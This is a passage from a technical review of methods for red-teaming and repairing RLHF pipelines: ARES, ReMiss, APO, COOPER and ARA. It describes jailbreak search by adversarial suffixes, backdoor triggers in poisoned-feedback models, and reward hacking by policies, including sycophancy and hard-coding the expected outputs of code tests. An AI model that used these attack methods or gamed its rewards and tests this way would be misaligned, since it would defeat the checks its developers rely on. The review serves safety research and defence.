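| Total failure of the policy only | 5 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
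| Total failure of the reward model only | 0 | 40 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Mild failure of both | 2 | 20 | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| Serious failure of both | 4 | 20 | 1.26 | 1.16 |
| Total failure of both | 5 | 40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Under the ARES rule, a mild joint failure is reinforced slightly less than the total failure of a single model. These differences compound with each success. Ignoring the rescaling, an instance that starts at 0.02 reaches the cap after 6 successes at a multiplier of 1.4, and after 12 at a multiplier of 1.2. An instance that reliably defeats only one of the models therefore eventually reaches the same cap.

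Adding the scores is a reasonable choice for ARES, which uses all three kinds of failure in its repair. It also helps early in a search. If joint failures are rare, multiplying the scores gives almost no guidance until the search happens to find one, whereas adding them lets the search first find prompts that beat one model and then vary those prompts. The drawback is that much of the search can go to an area full of policy-only failures, which ordinary attacks on the policy would have found anyway.

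The balance between the two terms depends on the scale of the rewards. In Skywork's published example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based version scores a correct answer to an arithmetic problem 23.0 and an incorrect one about 3.6. But in the experiments with gibberish answers described earlier, the Qwen-based version of the same size gave GPT-5's answers an average of only about 8. A reward of 8 adds 0.04 to the multiplier, while a judge's rating of 4 adds 0.16. If the 4-billion-parameter version has a similar scale, the judge's ratings influence the search more than the rewards do, and the search behaves much like an ordinary attack on the policy.

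The formula also sets an upper limit on the reward term but no lower limit. A reward of −10 subtracts 0.05, so the search gets somewhat less reinforcement when the reward model gives the harmful answer a very low score. That makes sense for a method that looks for joint failures.

Using the raw score $r$ causes a more basic problem. The reward model's training loss lets its zero point vary from prompt to prompt, while a joint failure depends on the gap between the harmful answer's score and the safe one's. Suppose two attacks both get a 4 from the judge. In the first, the reward model scores the harmful answer 20 and the safe one 25, so it ranks them correctly. In the second, it scores the harmful answer 5 and the safe one 0, so it ranks them wrongly. ARES multiplies the weights by 1.26 after the first attack and by 1.185 after the second, so it reinforces the policy-only failure more than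 the joint one. Replacing $r$ with the harmful answer's score minus the safe one's would fix this.

It is also unclear which score $r$ stands for, because the formula contains one reward and the procedure produces at least two. For a reward-only failure, $r$ has to be the score of the attacker's harmful answer. If it were the score of the policy's answer, a high value would only mean that the reward model gave a refusal a high score. For a joint failure, $r$ would naturally be the score of the policy's own answer.

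### What the search found

Liang and colleagues set the search to stop after 4,000 failures or 15,000 attempts, whichever came first. Its discovery rate was 63.5%, which implies about 6,300 attempts for 4,000 failures. The search took 9 hours on eight A100 GPUs. In a comparison, ARES took 6.75 hours to collect 3,000 prompts, against 8.5 for Ferret, 12 for FLIRT and 28 for APRT. But the other three methods count only successes against the policy, and the team does not state whether the ARES prompts included reward-only failures, which would make 3,000 easier to reach.

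The discovery rate shows that this pipeline was easy to break. It is harder to say how it broke without the missing split by failure type. If the policy failed on a share $a$ of attempts and the reward model on a share $b$, the joint share is

$$c=a+b-0.635.$$

With $a=0.60$, joint failures would make up 6.5% of attempts if $b=0.10$ and 46.5% if $b=0.50$, and no published result rules out either case. The reward model could correct most of the policy's failures without any repair in the first case, but would reinforce most of them in the second.

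One result gives a hint about $a$. Before the repair, the policy gave safe answers to only 28% of the prompts in the RedTeam test set. The name suggests that these prompts came from the search, though the team does not explain how it assembled the set. If they were a random sample of the recorded failures, the policy failed in roughly 72% of those failures, and the remaining 28% were mostly reward-only. But the 72% could be any mixture of policy-only and joint failures.

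The split would also depend on thresholds that Liang and colleagues leave open. They say the reward model fails when it gives harmful content a "high" score, but do not define "high". They also write that it scores the harmful answer against the safe one, which suggests a comparison rather than a fixed cutoff. If the harmful answer scores 12 and the safe one 15, a cutoff of 10 would count this as a failure, but a comparison would not.

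The threshold for the policy is a little clearer. The team treated any rating above 0 as unsafe when it checked the judge against human raters. If the search used the same rule, a vague reply with no usable guidance counted as a failure just as a complete plan did, and 63.5% overstates how often the pipeline failed in a seriously harmful way.

To test whether the adaptive weights help, the team repeated the whole procedure with uniform sampling and compared the repaired policies. The judge rated 95% of HarmBench answers fully safe with adaptive sampling and 88% with uniform sampling. On StrongReject, another set of harmful requests, the figures were 97% and 91%. Both policies scored 0.56 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

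These differences are large, but the test measures the search only through its effect on the repair. The paper does not report the discovery rate under uniform sampling, which would have measured the search directly. If both versions supplied the same number of failures, the benefit must have come from which failures the adaptive search found, since a higher discovery rate would have saved time without adding training data. If the uniform search supplied fewer, the benefit may have come from the extra data. Each result is also from a single run, as Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* filed with the paper, so it is unclear how much the scores would change if the search were rerun from a different random draw.

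### Components that only work together

Zymet and colleagues did compare a similar method, which attacks only the policy, with random choice. Their trained bandit raised the success rate from 25.2% to 56.7% against Mistral 7B and from 18.3% to 55.8% against Llama 3.3 70B. ARES seems likely to benefit from adapting too, though its targets and definition of success are different.

The gain came with less variety among successful attacks. On Llama 3.3, their average similarity rose from 0.266 to 0.353, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Most of the narrowing was in the requests. Against Mistral 7B, the bandit still used about 480 different tactics per 500 successes, compared with about 500 under random choice. Zymet and colleagues infer that the target models had defences against particular kinds of request but not particular tactics. ARES could detect a pattern like this because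 it keeps separate weights for topics and tactics.

The separate weights can't represent components that work only in certain combinations. Suppose a nurse persona succeeds only with questions about drugs and an auditor persona only with questions about fraud. ARES chooses the topic and the persona independently, so if both topics and both personas are equally likely, half the draws are mismatched. It can succeed more often only by favouring one matched pair at the expense of the other. The bandit evaluates each combination as a whole, so it can learn both pairs.

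Both methods must generalise from successes to untested options. ARES uses categories that people drew up in advance. The bandit uses numerical representations of the texts, and it learned more slowly when Zymet and colleagues replaced these with ones that were less well organised by meaning. The hand-made categories are easier to inspect, so a developer can see that a pipeline is weak on, say, fraud requests from professionals. But an instance in the wrong category will get credit from successes that have little to do with it.

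### Searching by the policy's implicit reward

ARES requires access to the reward model, which outsiders rarely have. Xie, Gao and colleagues tried to do without it in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024). They describe an attack as a search for prompts on which the reward ranks a harmful answer above a harmless one. They estimate that reward with the policy's implicit reward, which compares the policy with a reference model, as in DPO.

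Write $y^{+}$ for the harmless answer and $y^{-}$ for the harmful one. The team's measure, ReGap, is the difference between their implicit rewards:

$$\Delta(x)=\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}.$$

A positive value means the policy favors the harmless answer more than the reference model does. A value near or below zero means safety training had no useful effect on this prompt.

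The ReMiss attack searches for a readable suffix that minimizes ReGap when added to a harmful request. The harmful answer comes from an existing dataset, and the harmless one is the policy's response to the original request, usually a refusal. The search builds the suffix a piece at a time, keeping the most promising candidates at each step and penalizing text that is improbable under the reference model. ReMiss then fine-tunes a language model on the best suffixes so that it can generate new ones in seconds. The search needs the reference model and the probabilities that the target policy assigns to answers, but not the target's parameters.

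Most earlier attacks of this kind tried to make a chosen harmful answer more probable. Xie and colleagues found that ReGap was a better guide to which suffixes would succeed on Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. Given a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful suffix, ReGap ranked them correctly 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the probability of the harmful answer. Suffixes that pushed ReGap below zero almost always worked.

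The next table gives the success rates of ReMiss and three earlier attacks on new requests, with one attempt per request. An attack counted as a success if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. This test is crude, but ReMiss also beat AdvPrompter when language models judged the answers.

| Target | ReMiss | AdvPrompter | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 49.0% | 33.4% | 63.2% | 36.7% |
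| Vicuna 13B | 48.1% | 19.5% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.5% | 54.3% | 51.9% | 46.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Developers have long since replaced these models, so the figures matter now mainly as evidence about the method. The question for joint red-teaming is whether a low ReGap reveals an error in the reward model that trained the policy. In theory it can. If RLHF had reached its exact optimum, substituting the solution into the definition would give

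$$\Delta(x)=\frac{r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})}{\beta},$$

and a negative ReGap would mean that the reward model really did prefer the harmful answer.

Real training stops well short of that optimum and never covers most of the prompts an attacker might write. On an unfamiliar suffix, ReGap mostly reflects how the policy's training happened to generalise. The reward model might still score the harmful answer very low, in which case the suffix has exposed a failure of the policy alone. ReMiss cannot distinguish this from a joint failure because it never queries the reward model.

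ReGap also doesn't determine what the policy will do. Suppose that with some suffix the policy is twice as likely to refuse as to comply, while the reference model is four times as likely to refuse. ReGap is then $\log(2/4)$, or about −0.7, although the policy still favours refusing. ReGap can also be positive when the policy favours complying, as in the earlier DPO example. Llama 2 may be a real case of this. Its ReGap stayed positive on every test prompt, with or without a suffix, yet ReMiss succeeded on 10.6% of the requests when it had ten attempts at each.

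The choice of reference model further weakens the link to training. Xie and colleagues used the base version of Llama 2 7B as the reference for all their targets. That makes sense for Vicuna and the chat version of Llama 2, which both descend from Llama 2. Mistral 7B does not, so its ReGap compares two unrelated models and can't measure what Mistral's training changed. Mistral was still the easiest target. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on example conversations without a reward model, so a negative ReGap for Vicuna can't be evidence of a reward model error.

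When the team replaced the reference model with the much smaller TinyLlama, ReMiss still succeeded on 10.6% of requests to Llama 2 within ten attempts, but on none in a single attempt. It failed completely without a reference model. The team thinks the reference model keeps the search from optimizing only for making the refusal improbable. If so, the reference model helps mainly by steadying the search, and the attack's success is weak evidence that misjudged rewards caused the policy's failures.

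Xie and colleagues' test of five models trained on poisoned human feedback gives the idea a little more support. Each model had a secret phrase that made it behave harmfully. ReGap was negative for about 20% of prompts with no phrase, about 40% with another model's phrase, and nearly 99% with the model's own. However, the poisoned model itself had written the test's harmful answers in response to its secret phrase, so they were bound to be fairly probable when the phrase appeared again.

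ReMiss minimises the gap between the scores of two answers rather than the raw score of one, which would be useful with a real reward model. A developer who has both models could search for prompts that lower $r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})$ while raising the policy's probability of writing $y^{-}$. Such a search would target joint failures directly and avoid the arbitrary zero point in the ARES update. It would also cover attacks that ARES leaves out, since Liang and colleagues restrict their search to coherent requests and did not design ARES to defend against adversarial suffixes.

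## Repairing the reward model first and the policy second

ARES sorts failures by type because each type needs different training data. A wrong ranking can become a preference pair for the reward model, and a prompt that drew a harmful answer can go into another round of reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues fine-tune the reward model first, then use the repaired version to train the policy.

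| Failure | Added to the reward model's training data | Added to the policy's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-only | The safe answer as chosen, the attacker's harmful answer as rejected | Nothing |
| Policy-only | Nothing | The prompt |
| Joint | The safe answer as chosen, the policy's own harmful answer as rejected | The prompt |

Training the policy requires only prompts, because the policy generates new answers and the repaired reward model scores them. Both training sets also include two public datasets. HelpSteer2 contains general helpfulness data and is meant to preserve the models' abilities, while FalseReject contains harmless requests that look harmful and is meant to limit over-refusal.

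### What a preference pair teaches the reward model

The reward model learns from these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Write $\Delta$ for the safe answer's score minus the harmful answer's. The slope of the loss shows how hard a pair pushes the two scores apart:

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta}=\sigma(-\Delta).$$

If a fraud plan outscores the refusal by 5 points, the push is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. The push is 0.5 if the scores are equal and 0.007 if the refusal leads by 5 points. Training therefore concentrates on wrongly ranked pairs without anyone selecting them.

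This limits how much an ambiguity in the search affects the repair. The published procedure scores the attacker's harmful answer, but the pair for a joint failure contains the policy's answer. If the reward model already scored the policy's answer far below the refusal, the pair is redundant but does little harm.

The same formula suggests that ARES discards some useful data. It leaves policy-only failures out of the reward model's training data because the reward model already ranks the refusal first. But the margin may be only half a point, which gives the policy a weak correction. Such a pair would still produce a push of 0.38, so training on it would widen the gap.

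### Why the reward model comes first

For the second stage, Liang and colleagues use Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, with four answers to each prompt. Both methods compare each answer's score with the group's average, but only GRPO then divides the difference by the spread of the group's scores.

Suppose the policy answers the fraud prompt with two plans and two refusals. An unrepaired reward model scores each plan 20 and each refusal 15, for an average of 17.5. The plans are 2.5 points above average, so training makes them more likely. If the repair lowers each plan's score to 5, the average becomes 10 and the refusals are 5 points above it, so training on the same prompt makes refusals more likely instead.

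Liang and colleagues conclude that repairing only the policy would let joint failures persist, while repairing only the reward model would leave the policy's existing behavior unchanged. This argument is sound for an individual joint failure, but its importance for a whole pipeline depends on how common joint failures are. Although the unrepaired reward model limited improvement, the team's results suggest that it was often reliable. When they trained the policy on 3,000 ARES prompts with the original reward model, the share of fully safe answers rose from 75% to 86% on HarmBench and from 79% to 94% on StrongReject.

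A more direct test would use the prompts that ARES found, since joint failures should be more common among them than in public benchmarks. The team reports no such result for policy-only repair.

Even a perfect reward model can only score the answers that the policy writes. If all four answers to a prompt are fraud plans, training can favour the least bad plan but can't reinforce a refusal. If every RedTeam prompt had a 28% chance of a safe answer, the policy's overall rate before the repair, about 73% of the groups of four would contain both safe and unsafe answers. But if the policy always refused 28% of the prompts and never refused the others, no group would contain both, and training would have no refusals to reinforce on the prompts that needed them. The large improvement after training suggests that the policy sometimes refused prompts that it usually answered.

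### Results of the full repair

The whole procedure took about 13 hours on eight A100 GPUs. After the search, repairing the reward model took 2.5 hours and repairing the policy took 1.5. Both models were small, so larger models would need much more computing time.

The main baseline applies the same two-stage repair to about 10,800 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. Comparing ARES with this baseline tests whether ARES's data are better than generic data, but not whether repairing the reward model first is better than another order. The table gives the share of answers that the judge rated fully safe.

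| Test prompts | Original model | After initial RLHF | Repair with generic data | Repair with ARES data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedTeam | 27% | 28% | 67% | 96% |
| StrongReject | 76% | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| HarmBench | 66% | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 69% | 74% | 82% | 96% |

On HarmBench, the share of answers that were not fully safe fell from 25% to 12% with generic data and to 5% with ARES data. The difference between the two repairs is largest on RedTeam, but those prompts apparently came from the ARES search, which would favour the policy trained on its findings. The PKU-SafeRLHF result is more persuasive because the baseline trained on data from that collection and still did much worse there than ARES.

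One possible reason is that ARES targets the weaknesses of this pipeline. Another is that its pairs always contrast a harmful answer with a safe one. Pairs of two harmful answers, like those in the BeaverTails examples, do not train a reward model to prefer a refusal. The scoring may also add to the difference, because the judge counts only a complete refusal as fully safe, which favours a policy trained towards firm refusals over one trained to give cautious partial answers.

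The version of ARES with uniform sampling helps separate these explanations because its pairs have the same form but its search does not adapt. It only matched generic data on HarmBench and did slightly worse on StrongReject, whereas ARES with adaptive search beat generic data on both. The form of the pairs alone therefore does not seem to be enough to beat the larger generic dataset.

ARES also needed fewer examples. With 2,000 samples it reached 91% on HarmBench, already above the baseline with 10,800. The main results used 4,000.

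The team repeated the procedure with an altered version of Ministral 3 8B in place of Qwen3 8B to check that the results did not depend on one attacker model. The four safety rates ranged from 94% to 96%, and none differed from the first run by more than 2 percentage points.

### How the reward model changed

Liang and colleagues tested the reward model before and after its repair on *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark's safety section contains 740 pairs of responses. The correct choice is the refusal for harmful prompts and the helpful answer for harmless prompts with alarming wording.

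| Subset | Pairs | Correct before repair | Correct after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 100 | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Offensive requests | 100 | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| XSTest, harmful prompts | 154 | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| DoNotAnswer, harmful prompts | 136 | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| XSTest, harmless prompts | 250 | 95.2% | 93.4% |

Most of the improvement came from DoNotAnswer, a set of questions that a model should refuse, where the number of wrong rankings fell from 29 to about 7. On harmless prompts, the number rose from 12 to about 16.

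A reward model could produce this pattern by scoring all refusals a little higher, without getting better at recognising harm. Lambert and colleagues found an extreme case in Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, which ranked 90.4% of DoNotAnswer pairs correctly but only 41.6% of the harmless XSTest pairs. The repaired ARES reward model is far less extreme, so a blanket preference for refusals can't be the main explanation. A small general shift towards refusals is still possible, because it would change few rankings if most harmless pairs had wide score gaps.

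The published safety average rises from 93.2 to 97.6, but the two figures do not seem to use the same formula. RewardBench weights each subset by its number of pairs, which gives 93.2 before the repair and 96.8 after it. The published 97.6 is the unweighted average of the five subsets. With RewardBench's weighting, the gain is about 3.6 points instead of 4.4. Scores for chat and reasoning barely changed, and the largest loss was 0.4 points, on difficult chat questions.

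These results show that the repair carried over to pairs ARES had not generated, but not how well it fixed the errors ARES had found. A developer could measure that by holding back some of the reward-only and joint failures from training and checking how many the repaired reward model ranks correctly. The team does not report this test.

### The cost in refusals and general ability

Before RLHF, the original model wrongly refused 11% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The rate was 7% after initial RLHF and 10% after the ARES repair, compared with 9% after the repair with generic data. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, according to *Refusal Tokens* (2024), so the increase from 7% to 10% is seven or eight prompts. Each rate has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the increase could be due to chance.

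Some evidence suggests the increase is real, though. RewardBench's harmless subset draws on the same XSTest prompts, and the repaired reward model preferred a refusal on slightly more of them. A policy trained on its scores would likely refuse more often too.

The over-refusal rate stayed low because of the added data, as the team showed by leaving out each public dataset in turn.

| Data used in the repair | Safe answers on StrongReject | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | MMLU score |
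|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 97% | 10% | 0.56 |
| Without HelpSteer2 | 96% | 14% | 0.51 |
| Without FalseReject | 99% | 19% | 0.54 |

Leaving out FalseReject made the policy 2 points safer on StrongReject but nearly doubled its refusals of harmless prompts. A developer who looked only at the safety rate would have chosen this version. The repair uses FalseReject in both stages, so the comparison can't show whether it works mainly by correcting the reward model or by giving the policy more harmless prompts to train on.

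The repair seems to have done little harm to general ability, though the result depends on which earlier model is the baseline. The MMLU score rose from 0.48 after initial RLHF to 0.56 after ARES, which recovered most of the drop from the original model's 0.57. The generic repair reached 0.61. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ARES matched the original model's 0.82, while the generic repair fell to 0.77. Truthfulness fell by 2 points compared with initial RLHF, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, fell by 0.2 points.

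The drop to 0.48 is odd, because the initial RLHF also used HelpSteer2, the dataset that seems to protect the MMLU score during the repair. Liang and colleagues do not explain the drop. The initial training may have changed the format of the policy's multiple-choice answers more than its knowledge.

### How much the reward repair adds

To compare sources of red-teaming data, the team collected 3,000 successful prompts from each of FLIRT, Ferret, APRT and ARES. They trained only the policy on each set, using the original reward model. The last two rows of the table give results for the full repair.

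| Source of prompts | Reward model | Samples | StrongReject | HarmBench | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIRT | Original | 3,000 | 87% | 81% | 16% |
| Ferret | Original | 3,000 | 90% | 82% | 13% |
| APRT | Original | 3,000 | 92% | 83% | 19% |
| ARES | Original | 3,000 | 94% | 86% | 9% |
| ARES | Repaired | 2,000 | Not given | 91% | Not given |
| ARES | Repaired | 4,000 | 97% | 95% | 10% |

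With the reward model held fixed, the ARES prompts gave the safest policy and the fewest unnecessary refusals. The lead over APRT was only 2 to 3 points on the safety benchmarks, but 10 points on over-refusal. The comparison may favour ARES somewhat. Liang and colleagues built their own versions of the other methods and describe the attacker in each only as a Qwen3 8B model. If they used the ordinary version instead of the altered one used in ARES, it may have refused to write some of the strongest attacks.

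The best evidence that repairing the reward model helps comes from comparing the two smaller ARES runs. Repairing both models with 2,000 samples gave 91% on HarmBench, while repairing only the policy with 3,000 samples gave 86%. The extra 5 points can't come from more samples. If the 2,000 included reward-only failures, which supply no prompts to the policy, the policy learned from even fewer prompts.

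But the repair may have helped without correcting many wrong rankings. Fine-tuning on refusals and harmful answers also widens the score gap within pairs that the reward model already ranked correctly, and under Dr. GRPO, a wider gap produces a larger update. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores, however accurate the rankings are. A more accurate reward model can therefore be less effective for training a policy than a less accurate one. The team could have tested this explanation by multiplying the original reward model's scores by a constant greater than one before training the policy.

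The repair also makes the reward model more familiar with the prompts that the policy will train on. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Performance dropped sharply when a reward model had learned from different prompts than those used in reinforcement learning, and it also dropped when the reward model and policy started from different models. Among well-matched reward models, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. The tests measured general ability, so the results may not carry over to safety. But they suggest that the repair could have helped by matching the reward model to its task, and that its gain on RewardBench is a poor guide to how much it helped.

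*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a similar problem with using accuracy to predict policy quality. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but reward models with about the same accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

Two other studies repaired only the reward model and then trained policies with it. Pathmanathan and Huang compared their repaired reward model with the original on BeaverTails, using PPO, DPO and picking the best of 16 sampled answers. A Gemini model rated the resulting policies slightly less harmful in all three cases, even though the repaired reward model was slightly less accurate on ordinary pairs. For DPO, each reward model labeled pairs of answers from the same starting policy, so the benefit came from better labels.

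Tamber and colleagues measured general quality instead of safety. At $\beta = 0.02$, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the ordinary reward model beat its starting model in 52.5% of comparisons and lost in 40.3%. With the hardened reward model, it won 55.4% and lost 37.4%. A more strongly hardened reward model fitted held-out preference pairs worse than the ordinary one but produced a better policy. Both studies support repairing the reward model before training the policy, but the gains were modest, and neither team had searched for joint failures.

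ARES lacks several controls that would show what the reward repair contributes. One would repair the reward model and then train the policy on ordinary prompts, without the ones found by red-teaming, since repairing the reward model alone would not change the policy's answers. Another would apply the full repair to prompts from FLIRT, Ferret and APRT, to show whether searching for joint failures matters or whether any harmful prompts would work as well.

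The team also did not test the reverse order. If the policy is trained first and the reward model is repaired afterwards, with no further policy training, the final policy is the same as after policy-only repair. The 86% on HarmBench from policy-only repair is therefore indirect evidence against the reverse order, though it comes from 3,000 samples instead of 4,000.

Each configuration also ran only once. The two full repairs, which used different attackers, differed by at most 2 points on safety, so a 5-point gain seems unlikely to be noise, but two runs are too few to measure the variation. Repeated runs of policy-only and full repair on the same 3,000 failures would give a much more reliable estimate of the gain.

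ARES also repairs the reward model only once, then keeps it fixed while the policy trains. Training can push the policy towards any errors that remain, including ones the search missed because the earlier policy rarely wrote the answers that would expose them. A second search of the repaired pipeline found failures in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%, but the team did not use these failures for another round of repair.

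## Letting the policy and its evaluator adapt to each other during training

A one-time repair like the one in ARES cannot correct reward errors that appear as the policy changes. A developer can try to catch these errors by repeating the repair after each round of training, or by changing the scoring while the policy is still learning.

### What repeated repair achieves

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the whole RLHF procedure four times in a row. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled them in place of human raters. The team then trained a new reward model and a new policy.

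Over-optimisation shrank with each round but remained after the fourth, and most versions gained little after the third. Training each reward model on the preference data from all rounds worked better than using only the newest data. Starting each new policy from the original fine-tuned model was safest. When the team instead continued from the previous round's policy, the new policy's average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

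These models were tiny, with 410 million parameters in the policy and at most 160 million in the reward models. Still, the results suggest that a developer who repeats the ARES repair should pool the failures from every search and restart the policy each time, even though restarting discards earlier progress.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found similar trouble with a current 35-billion-parameter policy. They trained it for counselling and creative writing, each time with a fixed reward model. The reward kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Retraining the reward model on the bad habits the team had found did not prevent reward hacking in the next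 run.

### The reward model as an opponent

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), or APO, turns the alternation between the two models into a game. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another learns to tell them from real data. Write $\pi$ for the policy, $r$ for the reward model and $P_{\text{gold}}$ for a collection of "golden" answers that the method assumes to be good. The objective is

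$$\min_{r}\,\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{gold}}}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

The policy and the reward model train on a shared objective. The policy increases it by writing answers that score higher, and the reward model decreases it by widening the gap between its scores for the golden answers and the policy's. Each trains for one epoch while the other stays fixed. Two constraints keep the policy close to its reference model and the reward model close to human preferences.

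The reward model's turn is ordinary preference training, with the golden answer as the chosen response and the policy's current answer as the rejected one. The loss also includes a second term for pairs labelled by people. If the policy writes a fraud plan and the golden answer is a refusal, the two form the same kind of pair that ARES builds for a joint failure, without first searching for the failure.

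The drawback is that the policy's answer counts as worse than the golden answer even when it is equally good. As the policy improves, more of these labels become wrong, and the reward model may learn to recognise the style of the golden answers instead of their quality. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the golden answers for about 20,000 prompts.

The human preference pairs were essential. An ordinary reward model agreed with held-out human preferences 63.0% of the time, and one round of APO raised this to 66.7%. Without the human pairs, agreement fell to 56.6%, and the team judged the reward model too poor to train a policy. With the pairs, agreement reached 67.6% after three rounds, each of which trained a new reward model from the base model. When the team instead continued training the previous round's reward model, the third round failed to improve the policy.

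APO also produced better policies. GPT-4 preferred a policy trained with DPO to its starting model in 68.9% of comparisons when an ordinary reward model labelled the training data, and in 74.2% when an APO reward model labelled it. GPT-4 may favour policies that it indirectly helped to train, but human raters also preferred the APO versions on a sample of 100 prompts. The experiments did not cover online reinforcement learning such as PPO, where a policy can exploit the reward model's errors for much longer.

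### Updating both models at every step

*COOPER* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates both the policy and the reward model within each training step. The policy generates 16 solutions to each math problem, and the reward model is given a reference answer along with each solution it scores. GRPO updates the policy using these scores. The reward model then trains on a pair of solutions, one correct and one incorrect.

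A rule-based program, Math-Verify, chooses the correct solution from those the policy has just written. Another language model rewrites that solution to end in a wrong answer, and the program confirms that the new answer is wrong. If the program accepts none of the policy's solutions, the reward model skips that problem.

On a test set, 96% of the solutions the program accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct solutions because it often fails to read answers in an unusual format. These misses do little harm because Cooper needs only one reliable correct solution per problem.

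With the reward model fixed, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters reached about 58% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, then fell below 52% around step 120 as its training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. Its accuracy evidently kept falling, because the main results list it at 29.7%, compared with 54.6% before training. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.1%. The paper reports an average of 38.9% over five benchmarks for the policy trained with the fixed reward model, but the five published scores average 29.2%.

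The fixed reward model judged 89.4% of test solutions correctly, and the one that Cooper kept updating stayed around 89.7%, so a benchmark would have shown almost no difference between them. Updating prevented the collapse without making the reward model noticeably more accurate on ordinary solutions.

It is less clear how updating did this, because Cooper never trains the reward model directly on the wrong answers it scored highly. Its incorrect examples come from rewriting correct solutions. Hong and colleagues think the reward model's boundary between right and wrong keeps moving as the policy changes, which would stop an exploit from working for long.

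Using Math-Verify itself as the reward was simpler, also avoided the collapse, and did almost as well, averaging 57.5% over the five benchmarks against Cooper's 58.0%. Cooper shows that good outside labels can stabilise a learned evaluator, but where such labels exist, a developer may hardly need a learned evaluator.

### A second model that audits the reward

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model frozen and trains a second evaluator to detect when the reward model's scores are undeserved. Its method, ARA, first trains two models against each other. The Hacker is a language model trained to find answers with undeserved high scores. The Auditor is a small classifier that takes the reward model's internal activations for an answer and estimates the probability $A(x,y)$ that the answer is genuinely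 good.

The Hacker's objective is

$$\max_{H}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim H(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)+\lambda\log A(x,y)\,\big]-\beta_H D_{\mathrm{KL}}(H\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The logarithm is close to zero when the Auditor accepts an answer and strongly negative when it flags the answer as a likely exploit. The Hacker therefore does best with answers that score highly and avoid being flagged. The KL term keeps it from producing gibberish.

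The Auditor needs examples of both genuine answers and exploits. The genuine examples are answers that people preferred and that the team also checked against a measure of success for each task. The exploits come from the Hacker, but some of its high-scoring answers may be good. ARA therefore selects those that outscore the human-preferred answer but whose activations do not shift in the direction that normally separates preferred answers from rejected ones.

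In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains on a gated reward:

$$r_{\text{gated}}(x,y)=r(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how sharply the gate reduces the reward for answers the Auditor rates low. In one test, the reward model gave nearly equal average scores to 500 genuine answers (0.91) and 500 exploits (0.89), while the Auditor's ratings averaged 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits. With $\gamma=2$, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one rated 0.21 keeps 4%.

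Multiplying a reward by a gate value below 1 lowers it only if the reward is positive. A Bradley–Terry score has no fixed zero point, so an exploit could score −4, and multiplying by 0.04 would raise this to −0.16, rewarding the exploit. The published scores near 0.9 suggest that the team rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which avoids the problem, but it could still occur if a developer applied the formula to raw scores.

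The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Gaming is how often it exploits the visible tests in a coding task, for example by hard-coding the expected output.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
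| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% |
| PPO with an average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

ARA removed most of the sycophancy that PPO had added and kept almost all of the gain in helpfulness. The most useful comparison is with the retrained reward model, because that baseline learned from the same Hacker's answers. Beigi and colleagues attribute ARA's 6.7-point lead on sycophancy to continuous auditing. They argue that a policy can eventually find a way around a reward model that developers repaired once, whereas the Auditor checks every answer throughout training.

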